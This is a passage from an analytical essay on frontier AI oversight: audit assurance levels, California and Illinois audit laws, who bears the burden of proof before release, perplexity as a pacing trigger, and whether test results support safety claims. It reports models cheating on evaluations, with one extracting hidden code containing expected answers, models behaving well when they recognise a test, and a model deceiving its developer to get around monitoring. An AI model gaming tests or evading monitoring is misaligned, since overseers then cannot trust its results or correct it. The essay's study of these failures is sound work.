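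At AAL-2, the auditor is supposed to detect this with a statistical signature. One way is to send the same prompts to the audited copy and to the public service, and compare how often each answer appears. Suppose the audited copy gives a certain answer 70% of the time and the public one 60%. With about 360 samples from each, the auditor has an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the difference is only one percentage point, the auditor needs about 33,000 samples from each. To detect that the rate of altered payments has doubled from 1 to 2 in 10,000, it needs about 235,000 from each.

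A signature therefore works well for detecting that a company has replaced one model with another, because a replacement changes many answers at once. It can easily miss a change in rare behaviour, even though a safety claim may depend on that behaviour. The auditor should also send its prompts from ordinary accounts, because a company that recognised the auditor's requests could answer them with the audited model and give everyone else a different one.

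Cryptography allows a stricter comparison. The auditor can calculate a hash of the model's weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single number. A secure chip in the data centre then signs a record containing the hash of the model it has loaded, and the auditor checks that the two codes match. This is a simple form of hardware attestation, which Brundage and colleagues reserve for AAL-4. The check does not detect changes to the instructions or filters unless the developer includes them in the record. OpenMined, which builds privacy software, has tried related technology with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, so that an evaluator and a developer can run a test without sharing their secrets. So far they have used it only on small systems outside production.

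Even if the audited system is identical to the one in use, that holds only until the next update. Under one proposal, an audit's conclusion would lapse or drop to a lower level of assurance when a material change occurs. But nobody has agreed on which changes are material, and an auditor who re-examined everything after each small adjustment would never finish.

### What the laws require

Two California laws that Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 regulate AI auditors without requiring any developer to hire one. The first, SB 813, gives a state agency until the start of 2028 to publish criteria for "independent verification organizations". According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider whether an applicant has technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest and is not controlled by the company it assesses. That company may pay the evaluator at market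 rates, but the fee may not depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending an evaluator, for instance after a misleading report or a lapse in cybersecurity.

The second law covers a wider group of auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must open a public registry by January 2029, and from then on nobody may sell or conduct a covered AI audit without registering. Auditors may not look for a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier draft also barred them from accepting one for 12 months afterwards, but the legislature dropped this. The public will be able to report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General.

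SB 813 also lost its main incentive for developers in the legislature. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that under an early version, courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified system had taken reasonable care, so an injured person would have had to prove otherwise. Under the final law, an audit that followed a recognised standard is relevant evidence but not conclusive. This is fairer to the injured person, especially while audits are weak, but it gives developers less reason to pay for one. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes the framework as voluntary.

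The audit that the law covers is also narrower than its name suggests, since it assesses the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes a draft that also covered assessments against an "advanced safety standard". Without those assessments, an auditor could truthfully report that a company's controls meet the law and still have no opinion on whether its model is safe.

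Illinois's SB 315 requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, and sets rules on what auditors can see and what the company has to publish. It goes further than California's SB 53, which relies on disclosure. According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend a licensing scheme, which lawmakers could consider in early 2027. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models also requires independent external evaluation, unless the developer can't find a qualified evaluator.

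The only federal arrangement is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A company that broke the accord by dismissing its auditor would not be breaking the law.

A legal duty does not guarantee a useful audit. A 2021 New York City law requires audits of AI hiring tools, which would include the applicant-ranking software discussed earlier. In the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva write that the law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change what employers do. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, O'Shaughnessy also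 says that companies that commission an assessment only because the law demands it tend to do the minimum. He has a point, but if assessment is voluntary, the companies with the most to hide can skip it.

Newsom also asked a panel of experts whether California should set standards for an adequate audit and require evaluators to work inside the most advanced developers. As described earlier, the panel proposed in November that the state should license auditors and consider choosing them for the companies.

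### Evaluators inside the company

Some developers have already agreed to give outside evaluators access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic, which he heads, to giving a team from an organisation such as METR ongoing access close to an employee's. The evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

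An embedded evaluator can notice things that a visitor cannot. If engineers rush a training run in March, an evaluator who was there may know about it, but an auditor who arrives in June depends on what people wrote down. The arrangement could come close to AAL-3 in length and access. But at that level the auditor may examine anything in the company, and someone other than the developer must pay it.

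The terms on publication are more contentious. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Anthropic's evaluators could publish their findings, but the company would keep the right to remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information. It could not remove a finding just for being unfavourable. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, thinks safety has already lost if a company reserves this right at the outset. That seems too strong, since some details would help attackers. The exception for proprietary information is more worrying, because a company could apply it to almost anything it does.

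A column in the Financial Express suggests a sensible compromise in which an independent reviewer with security expertise would decide what to withhold from the public, but the evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for any redaction and the existence of a serious disagreement would remain on record. More than 200 researchers and evaluators made a similar demand in an open letter they signed in September. Jefferson Public Radio reports that they want evaluators to have full editorial control and the same access as the company's own safety staff. They also want each company to give several groups access, which would make it harder for one friendly evaluator to speak for all.

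Critics also doubt that embedded evaluators would stay independent. Chiodo predicts that they will get a desk, go to the Friday drinks and find it hard to criticise people who have become almost friends. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards, speaking to Krywko, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". The banking precedent gives this fear some support. Carmen Segarra, whom the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had assigned to examine Goldman Sachs, secretly recorded meetings that she said showed her colleagues being too deferential to the bank. The New York Fed, which had dismissed her in 2012, rejected her account. Those examiners worked for a public authority and the bank could not choose them, so evaluators whom a developer chooses have more reason to be careful about criticising it.

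Rotating evaluators would reduce the risk that they become friends with the company's staff, though each new team would need time to learn how the company works. Chiodo thinks auditors need access to people more than to documents, because an auditor with a million files and nobody to ask learns about as much as one with no files. Such access makes some risk of friendship hard to avoid.

The model may also behave differently with insiders. In August 2026, Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, gave frontier models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company. An evaluator using an employee's account could therefore see slightly better behaviour than a customer would, and should run some tests from an ordinary customer account.

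OpenAI's agreements with Apollo Research and three other assessors, described earlier, date only from 16 November, so it is too early to judge them by the assessors' findings.

### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

Keller Scholl, an independent policy analyst, thinks that a market in auditors would fail however good the standards were. Scholl's *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* compares the auditors to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled loans into securities and paid an agency to rate them. If one agency refused the top rating, the bank could go to a more lenient competitor. A strict agency lost business at once, while the penalties for a lenient one came years later and never threatened its survival.

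Scholl was criticising a proposal for the government to license verification organisations and to give developers who volunteer for certification some protection from lawsuits. California's final law offers no such protection, so developers there have less to gain from a lenient certificate. The rest of his argument still applies, because an auditor who fails a client's model may not be hired to assess the next one, even though SB 813 prohibits fees that depend on the result.

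A developer can get a favorable opinion by shopping around, even if every auditor is honest. Suppose a system should fail, and each auditor independently has an 80% chance of noticing. If the developer can try five auditors and publish only the report it likes, the chance that at least one passes the system is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Requiring developers to disclose every audit they begin would remove most of this advantage, because readers would see any failures beside the pass.

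Defenders of auditing can reply that a firm's reputation is worth more than one client. Arthur Andersen lost its customers after fraud came to light at the energy company Enron, which it audited, but by then investors had already lost their money. Scholl notes that governments have since been reluctant to let another large accounting firm collapse. He also suggests that some buyers of AI may prefer lenient certification, because others would bear some of the harm from an accident.

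A field experiment in India tested almost exactly this complaint. In Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute had to submit yearly audits by private firms that they chose and paid. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the state's environmental regulator for two years and randomly divided 473 plants into two groups (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). The 240 plants in the control group continued to hire their own auditors.

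For the other 233 plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Technicians then repeated the auditors' measurements at a random sample of the plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of readings for particles in chimney smoke were above the legal limit. Repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many of the false readings fell just under the limit, which suggests that the auditors were writing down whatever number would pass. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some audit firms worked under both systems, and the same auditors reported more honestly at the plants that had not hired them. Plants under the new rules then reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations,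 with most of the reduction at the worst polluters.

The results confirm Scholl's diagnosis but also show that changing the incentives can repair a market for auditors. The researchers made the changes together, so nobody can say exactly how much each contributed. Adopting only the central pool might have a much smaller effect.

The remedy is harder to copy for AI audits than for smoke measurements. In Gujarat, a technician could return to the same chimney and check whether the auditor had reported the smoke level truthfully. Nobody can measure a model's chance of causing a catastrophe, so an auditor's estimate of it can't be checked this way. A regulator could still have another team repeat a sample of an auditor's tests. It could also give auditors models with planted flaws, as in the hidden-objective experiment, and record who finds them.

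Accuracy bonuses would partly answer another of Scholl's objections, that random assignment removes the competition meant to make auditors improve their methods, because auditors could compete for bonuses instead of clients. But they would then have a reason to get good at finding the kinds of flaw that regulators know how to plant.

There are also very few auditors to assign. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on evaluating frontier AI safety at specialised organisations. If only two teams in the country can assess biological risks, choosing between them at random does little. Other professions consider an auditor's independence at risk when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. An auditor that worked only for frontier developers would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to stay below 15%, and there are hardly that many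 frontier developers.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers, a regulator's fund or a levy on the industry could pay for audits, but do not yet recommend one. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants companies and governments to pool the money, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. Insurers have good reason to want accurate audits because they pay when the auditor is wrong, but this gives them no reason to care about losses they don't cover.

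Access may be a bigger problem than money, however. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California Assemblymember, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators say they have to be careful because they want the companies to let them back in. An evaluator paid entirely from a public fund would have the same worry if the developer still decided whom to admit. The California panel's idea that the state might assign evaluations would address this more directly than a pool, as long as a developer could not refuse its assigned evaluator.

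## Who must prove what before an AI system is trained or released

An evaluator may have full access to a model and still not know whether it is dangerous. The law can decide in advance whether the developer may go ahead in that case. In California it may, provided it has published what the statute requires. Critics want the developer to show first that the model is safe enough, and in November 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both moved partway towards that position.

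### Disclosure before requirements

California's legislature first took the stricter approach and passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and turned to a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), they recommended a "trust but verify" approach.

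People who favour this approach think legislators know too little to write good requirements. A test for dangerous models that looks sensible today may measure the wrong thing in two years, and companies would keep passing it because the statute still required it. In 2025, the International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, described the evidence dilemma between acting too early and acting too late. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee quoted the report's warning when analysing SB 53. Supporters of the bill hoped that a law could ease the dilemma by producing the missing evidence. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) calls the law's transparency measures "evidence-generating".

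In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) argue that policy should follow evidence but should also cause people to produce it. They propose that governments encourage testing before release, get companies to disclose more about their safety practices, monitor harm after release, and protect outside researchers who look for flaws.

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. With each new frontier model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments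 and say how far outsiders took part in them. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law protects employees who report serious dangers, and it prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but no official can refuse a release.

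SB 53's computing threshold may already miss some of the most capable models, which the law is meant to gather evidence about. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. SB 53 also counts later fine-tuning, so a court might arrive at a higher figure.

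New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, was originally stricter. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the text close to that of California's law, though New York will give developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

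Singer, Ziosi and colleagues defend this approach in their Carnegie report by arguing that the companies have most of the relevant expertise. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* adds that disclosure gives later regulation a basis without halting a valuable technology. The Carnegie writers do not think SB 53 is enough in the long run, and they want stronger evaluators, fuller reports of serious incidents, and a response to the possibility that AI will fully automate its own development. They disclose that one of them has since joined Anthropic and another has joined the state office that receives the reports.

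A disclosure law depends heavily on its definitions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a 2022 federal law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents. Four years later, nobody had settled which incidents count. SB 53 has a similar problem. When a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, the developer must report it only if the episode shows a "materially increased" catastrophic risk, and the developer is the first to judge whether it does.

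### Safety before permission

Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) propose the opposite rule in *Affirmative safety*. Before building or deploying a high-risk system, a developer would have to present evidence that its activities keep each severe risk below a limit set by a regulator. The paper suggests evidence from the model's behaviour, internal workings and training. The developer would also have to show that it is fit to handle the model, for example that it can protect the weights from theft and respond to an emergency.

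Supporters of this rule argue that the developer should have to show its model is safe because it chooses whether to build the model, earns the money from it and can run any test it likes. The people an accident would injure can do none of these things. If the developer cannot explain why its model is safe, supporters say, those people should not have to bear the risk while it finds out.

The argument also appeals to some conservatives. In *Society Is Not Software*, Littlejohn, of the think tank American Compass, describes a government adviser who wanted to let AI spread and then legislate against particular harms as they appeared. Littlejohn thinks the adviser was treating society like a program that can be patched. He cites Edmund Burke's view that the innovator bears the burden of proof because breaking an institution is much easier than restoring it.

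Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) explain in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* how a demand for evidence can become a reason to do nothing. Tobacco companies in the 1960s and oil companies in the 1980s called for more research before regulation, and the delay protected their profits. AI companies also control much of the evidence, and harms nobody has seen before are the hardest to document in advance. A legislature that insists on strong proof will therefore tend to neglect those harms, even if everyone involved is honest.

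Casper and his co-authors still want governments to ask for evidence. They list 15 regulatory goals for uncovering and studying AI risks, many of which a supporter of SB 53 could accept. The two sides largely agree on what evidence to collect but disagree about what developers may do in the meantime. This explains how *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, can welcome the disclosures and still call transparency insufficient. The group points out that the California report's experts saw the evidence of weapons risks grow between their draft in March 2025 and the final version in June.

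The strongest objection to affirmative safety is that nobody may be able to supply the proof, because measurement alone cannot show that a catastrophe is unlikely enough. If a regulator insisted on certainty, the rule would amount to a ban. Wasil and his co-authors avoid this by asking for evidence that risk is below a threshold, but someone still has to decide how convincing that evidence must be.

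### A trial that could not settle the question

A randomised trial shows why it matters who must prove what. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with the kind of laboratory work needed to make a virus. The trial recruited 153 people with little experience. It randomly gave about half of them access to AI models as well as the internet, and the rest had only the internet.

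The main measure was whether a participant completed a core sequence of tasks. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 did (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, a standard calculation gives a range of possible effects, from AI cutting the completion rate by more than three quarters to nearly tripling it. A trial of this size would have had an 80% chance of detecting a benefit only if AI had raised the rate to about 22%.

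The researchers also combined the results of the individual tasks, where there were many more successes. They estimated that AI made a participant about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A value of 1 would mean no effect. This suggests a modest benefit, but the data are also consistent with AI slightly reducing the chance of success or more than doubling it.

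Suppose a regulator considers a model dangerous if it more than doubles a beginner's chance of success. If the uncertainty has the usual bell shape on a logarithmic scale, the trial implies a probability of about 13% that the true figure is above 2. Whether 13% is too much depends on how bad each mistake would be. Let *H* be the harm from releasing a dangerous model and *B* the benefit lost by holding back a safe one. Holding the model back is the better choice if the probability of danger is greater than

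*B* / (*B* + *H*).

When *H* is 20 times *B*, this limit is 1/21, or about 5%, so the regulator should hold the model back. When *H* is 5 times *B*, the limit is about 17%, so the regulator should release it. The decision changes when the ratio of *H* to *B* is roughly 7, and the trial doesn't help determine what the ratio should be.

Legislators seldom write such a ratio into law, but they choose one implicitly when they assign the burden of proof. If the government must show that the model more than doubles the chance of success, it fails, because the best estimate is that the model multiplies that chance by 1.4. If the developer must instead show with 95% confidence that the model does not more than double it, the developer fails too. The same results from 153 people could therefore justify a release in one country and a ban in another.

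The trial's age is a further problem for whichever side has to rely on it. Participants used the models available in the summer of 2025, and the results appeared in February 2026. Anyone making a claim about a newer model must either argue that the old result still applies or pay for another trial, and the developer may have replaced that model too by the time the new results appear.

### Decisions based on what a developer cannot rule out

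Developers have sometimes placed the burden of proof on themselves. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied the safeguards it had reserved for models that could substantially help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but said it could no longer rule the ability out through testing, as it had for earlier models. OpenAI gave a similar reason in February 2026 for treating GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework.

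When the evidence resembles the laboratory trial, a developer can sensibly switch to arguing that its safeguards keep the model safe, even before anyone has proved the model dangerous. If the developer waits for proof, that proof might come from an attack. Switching early also avoids a long dispute about exactly how capable the model is.

"Cannot rule out" is still a vague standard. No finite test can completely rule out a rare ability, so a strict reading would apply to every model, and a company that never states how much confidence it needs can decide at any point that it has enough. Anthropic and OpenAI released these models with added safeguards. If admitting that they couldn't rule out an ability had meant cancelling a release, I suspect both companies would have been more likely to decide that they had ruled it out.

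The company also decides what its admission requires it to do. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards that its own framework required at that level. OpenAI answered that the requirement applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods, and that the company had complied with SB 53. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* says that when commitments conflict with shipping a model, "the commitments seem to give way". OpenAI's reading may have been right, but OpenAI wrote the ambiguous rule and was also the first to interpret it.

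### The proposals of November 2026

Anthropic's draft federal bill would require large developers to test for serious risks and publish safety plans, but the government would have to prove to a federal judge that a model poses a foreseeable, near-term risk of very large harm. Baker Botts explains that this harm must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. Only the Department of Commerce could bring the case, and the bill would bar every other federal agency from suspending the model.

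Outside evaluators would help the department, since they would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk of this kind. But the department would still have to persuade a judge that a harm on this scale was near, and with evidence like that from the laboratory trial, it would almost certainly lose. The incidents that developers have recently disclosed have caused nothing comparable. There is a good reason to make this hard, because an official who can stop a model without going to court can also use that power against a company the government dislikes.

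On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive proposed something much stricter. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause in AI development as infeasible and undesirable, but wants it to go slowly enough to be safe. He suggests five principles for legislation, which Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* summarise:

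- Developers would assess the risks of every frontier model when they begin to train it or use it internally, not only before they sell it.
- Government agencies, or private bodies they license, would test frontier models and could block a release or a training run.
- Evaluators with access like an employee's would work inside each company.
- A developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successor.
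- A qualified agency would stop models that reach certain levels of capability without safety and security to match.

Parekh, who spent two decades at Goldman Sachs, thinks the second and fifth principles together come close to requiring a licence to train, since an agency could stop a training run even without an imminent risk. That power is hard to reconcile with the draft bill that law firms were describing only weeks before. The draft would also override some state laws, whereas Amodei wants federal law mainly to set a minimum that states can exceed. Anthropic would have to rewrite much of the bill to match the essay.

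The waiting period gives people time to examine a model, but it requires less proof than it may appear to. It ends on a fixed date whatever they find, unless an agency uses its separate power to block the release. The Institute for Security and Technology noticed a related weakness in a proposal to have the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation run compulsory tests. The center could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. Under such a rule, a developer could release a model before testing was finished if the evaluator was understaffed, even though the rule appears to put the burden of proof on the developer.

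Anthropic has already begun a 14-day version of the wait and has delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders never saw the original date and that Anthropic alone decides when it has done enough. The 14-day rule also exempts safety research, so the company decides what counts as safety work and what counts as making models more capable.

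thezvi supports independently audited risk assessments but doubts that anyone can specify one that a reluctant company would find hard to game. The large developers already test their models before release, he adds, so a duty to test changes little unless failing has consequences. Representative Greg Casar wants to go further than any of this. According to Common Dreams, he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would ban AI too powerful for people to control.

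OpenAI published its own statement a few hours after Amodei's essay. OpenAI wants limits on how far AI may surpass people, even if developers align it perfectly, because people may be unable to control something far beyond their understanding. It would also put the burden of proof on developers at each capability threshold, but does not say who would enforce this. Its main complaint was that it makes costly safety decisions without knowing whether its competitors follow comparable standards. A shared standard would help with that even if no regulator read the evidence.

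The table shows roughly what each rule would do with a new model whose only evidence on biological weapons was a trial like Hong's.

| Rule | Who has to act | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The developer summarises its risk assessment in public. | It releases the model. |
| Anthropic's draft bill | The Department of Commerce asks a judge to halt the model. | The department loses and the release goes ahead. |
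| Amodei's principles | An agency decides whether the model's safeguards match its abilities. | The agency could block the model, depending on where it sets the threshold. |
| OpenAI's statement | The developer demonstrates sufficient safeguards. | Unclear, because nobody has the job of rejecting the demonstration. |

### Perplexity as a trigger

A rule that shifts the burden of proof at a threshold needs a way to tell when a model has reached it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposes a measure based on how well a model predicts text. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's figures as a first step.

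A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If the model gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ, its loss is

*L* = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*,

and its perplexity is e to the power *L*. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 1/10 has a perplexity of 10. Pachocki's argument for using it is that new abilities tend to emerge as prediction improves, including abilities for which nobody has yet written a test. He expects AI to help drive major advances in training methods as soon as 2027, perhaps faster than monitoring can improve, and wants developers to agree on a limit before then.

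The figures are hard to compare between companies, partly because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a page equally well, but one company's software splits the page into 250 tokens and the other's into 200. If the first model has a perplexity of 10, the second has 10^(250/200), or about 17.8. Dividing the loss by the number of characters would fix this, but the choice of text also matters. Mint's *Explained* reports that Pachocki admits developers use different test data and train on different mixtures. When Anthropic published its own curve in December, it used its own data and units to measure loss, so readers could compare only the shapes of the two curves, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026).

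Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's figures either, because they come from the company's internal code, according to Infocom. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily prepare a common set of texts for all the companies. That seems right as long as the texts stay secret, since a developer could train on any it had seen.

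Perplexity also measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and much of the recent progress has come later, from reinforcement learning. This is the first objection that Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, raises in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). According to his figures, reported in 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the less capable model first. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are close together on OpenAI's graph despite nearly three years between them.

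Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could make a model's loss look worse without weakening the model. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite, because it would assign some correct tokens a probability of zero, yet it could still be very capable. A smaller distortion would be harder to spot. If a model with a perplexity of 10 gave one correct token in every hundred a probability of one in a million, its perplexity would rise to about 11.2, and the company could claim to be further from the limit. Auditors would have to read the training code and try to bring out hidden abilities.

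A limit on the first stage of training could also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier. Anthropic says it has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents. As well as loss, Kaplan would therefore track how capable the finished model is, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

Larsen and colleagues still think a limit on perplexity would do more good than harm if a reasonable third party enforced it. They consider it harder to game than a promise to write an adequate safety case, since it at least involves a number. They worry more that companies would keep improving their training methods while the limit held, then advance very quickly once someone relaxed or broke it.

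Even a perfect measure would only determine when a developer has to prove something. OpenAI has proposed monitorability as the first test but has not said what result would be good enough. Without that standard, two developers at the same perplexity could present quite different evidence and both claim to have passed.

### Documents written for the law

Disclosure laws have the side effect of giving companies a reason to promise less. SB 53 requires a developer to follow the framework it publishes and lets the Attorney General penalise it for failing to, so every ambitious promise in the framework is a legal risk. A company can reduce that risk by committing to less in the framework and stating its higher ambitions elsewhere.

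Anthropic and OpenAI now have two frameworks each. Anthropic wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. thezvi takes this as proof that Anthropic will make one submission for the law and another "for real" if necessary. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 and has kept its Preparedness Framework alongside it.

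Anthropic and OpenAI give similar reasons for keeping voluntary safety policies alongside their legal compliance frameworks. When Anthropic announced its compliance framework in December 2025, it said its voluntary policy would continue to reflect what it considers best practice, even where that goes beyond or differs from the law. OpenAI calls its Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and says it includes internal practices beyond current legal requirements. OpenAI's governance framework applies the relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework to specific regulatory duties.

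I find this reply reasonable but not very reassuring. A company that could be fined for missing any of its goals would set lower goals, and separate documents let it try stricter practices without that threat. Yet by the companies' own account, the more demanding promises are in the documents they are freer to change. The law's ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk applies wherever a developer makes them, including in those documents. California could therefore act if Anthropic lied about its safeguards in its voluntary policy, but it would probably have no case if Anthropic openly dropped a safeguard that only that policy promised.

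California could narrow the gap by requiring more detail in the legal document. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list the level of detail among the choices the state still has to make. Requiring more would give officials more to check, but it would also give companies another reason to promise only what they already do.

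## Whether test results on frontier models can carry safety claims

Whichever document a developer files, much of its evidence comes from tests of the model. Everyone who relies on those tests infers that because nobody saw dangerous behaviour in the test, none will occur in use. Even with enough trials, that conclusion needs four premises: the test measured the right thing, the model performed as well as it could, it behaves in use as it did in the test, and customers receive the system that the evaluators tested.

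During 2026, evidence appeared against all four, much of it from OpenAI about its own models.

### What a pass is worth

Suppose 10% of new frontier models are dangerous in a particular way, and a test catches 70% of the dangerous ones but wrongly fails 5% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are dangerous and 30 of those pass. Of the 900 safe models, 855 pass. A model that passes therefore has a 30 in 885 chance of being dangerous, or about 3.4%.

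Now suppose that dangerous models often recognise the test and behave well, so that it catches only 30% of them. This time 70 dangerous models pass along with the same 855 safe ones, and the chance rises to 70 in 925, or about 7.6%. In general, if a share *p* of models is dangerous, the test catches a share *d* of those, and it wrongly fails a share *f* of the safe ones, then the chance that a passed model is dangerous is

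*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

If *d* falls as low as *f*, the formula gives back *p*, and the test has told nobody anything.

A developer would report a pass in either case, and a reader could not tell whether the 3.4% or the 7.6% figure applied. To know *d*, the tester has to run the test on models already known to be dangerous. Few such models exist, so researchers plant flaws in models, as in the hidden-objective experiment. A planted flaw may be easier to find than one that training produced by accident.

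### Tests that measure the wrong thing

OpenAI uses coding benchmarks to track how close its models are to doing dangerous kinds of work on their own. In February 2026, its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* advised researchers to stop using that popular but increasingly contaminated benchmark and switch to SWE-bench Pro. By July, OpenAI had audited SWE-bench Pro and withdrawn its advice. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. A review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks, while experienced software engineers, with five reviewing each task, found 249.

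Faults in a test can make a model's score too low or too high. Some tests reject working code because it lacks a detail that the instructions never mentioned, which makes the model look less capable than it is. Underestimating the model is dangerous if the developer wants to argue that it is incapable of serious harm. Other tests check so little that incomplete work passes.

Frontier models went from passing 23.3% of the tasks in a popular coding benchmark to passing 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, even if it solved every sound one. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

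Cheating of this kind also prevented METR from making a reliable measurement in June. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR (2026) had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR treats such attempts.

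| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust, but it still concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond the state of the art and could not fully automate AI research. The conclusion may well be right, but OpenAI supplied those other scores, and METR's own measurement, which was supposed to be the independent part, contributed little.

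### Whether the model did its best

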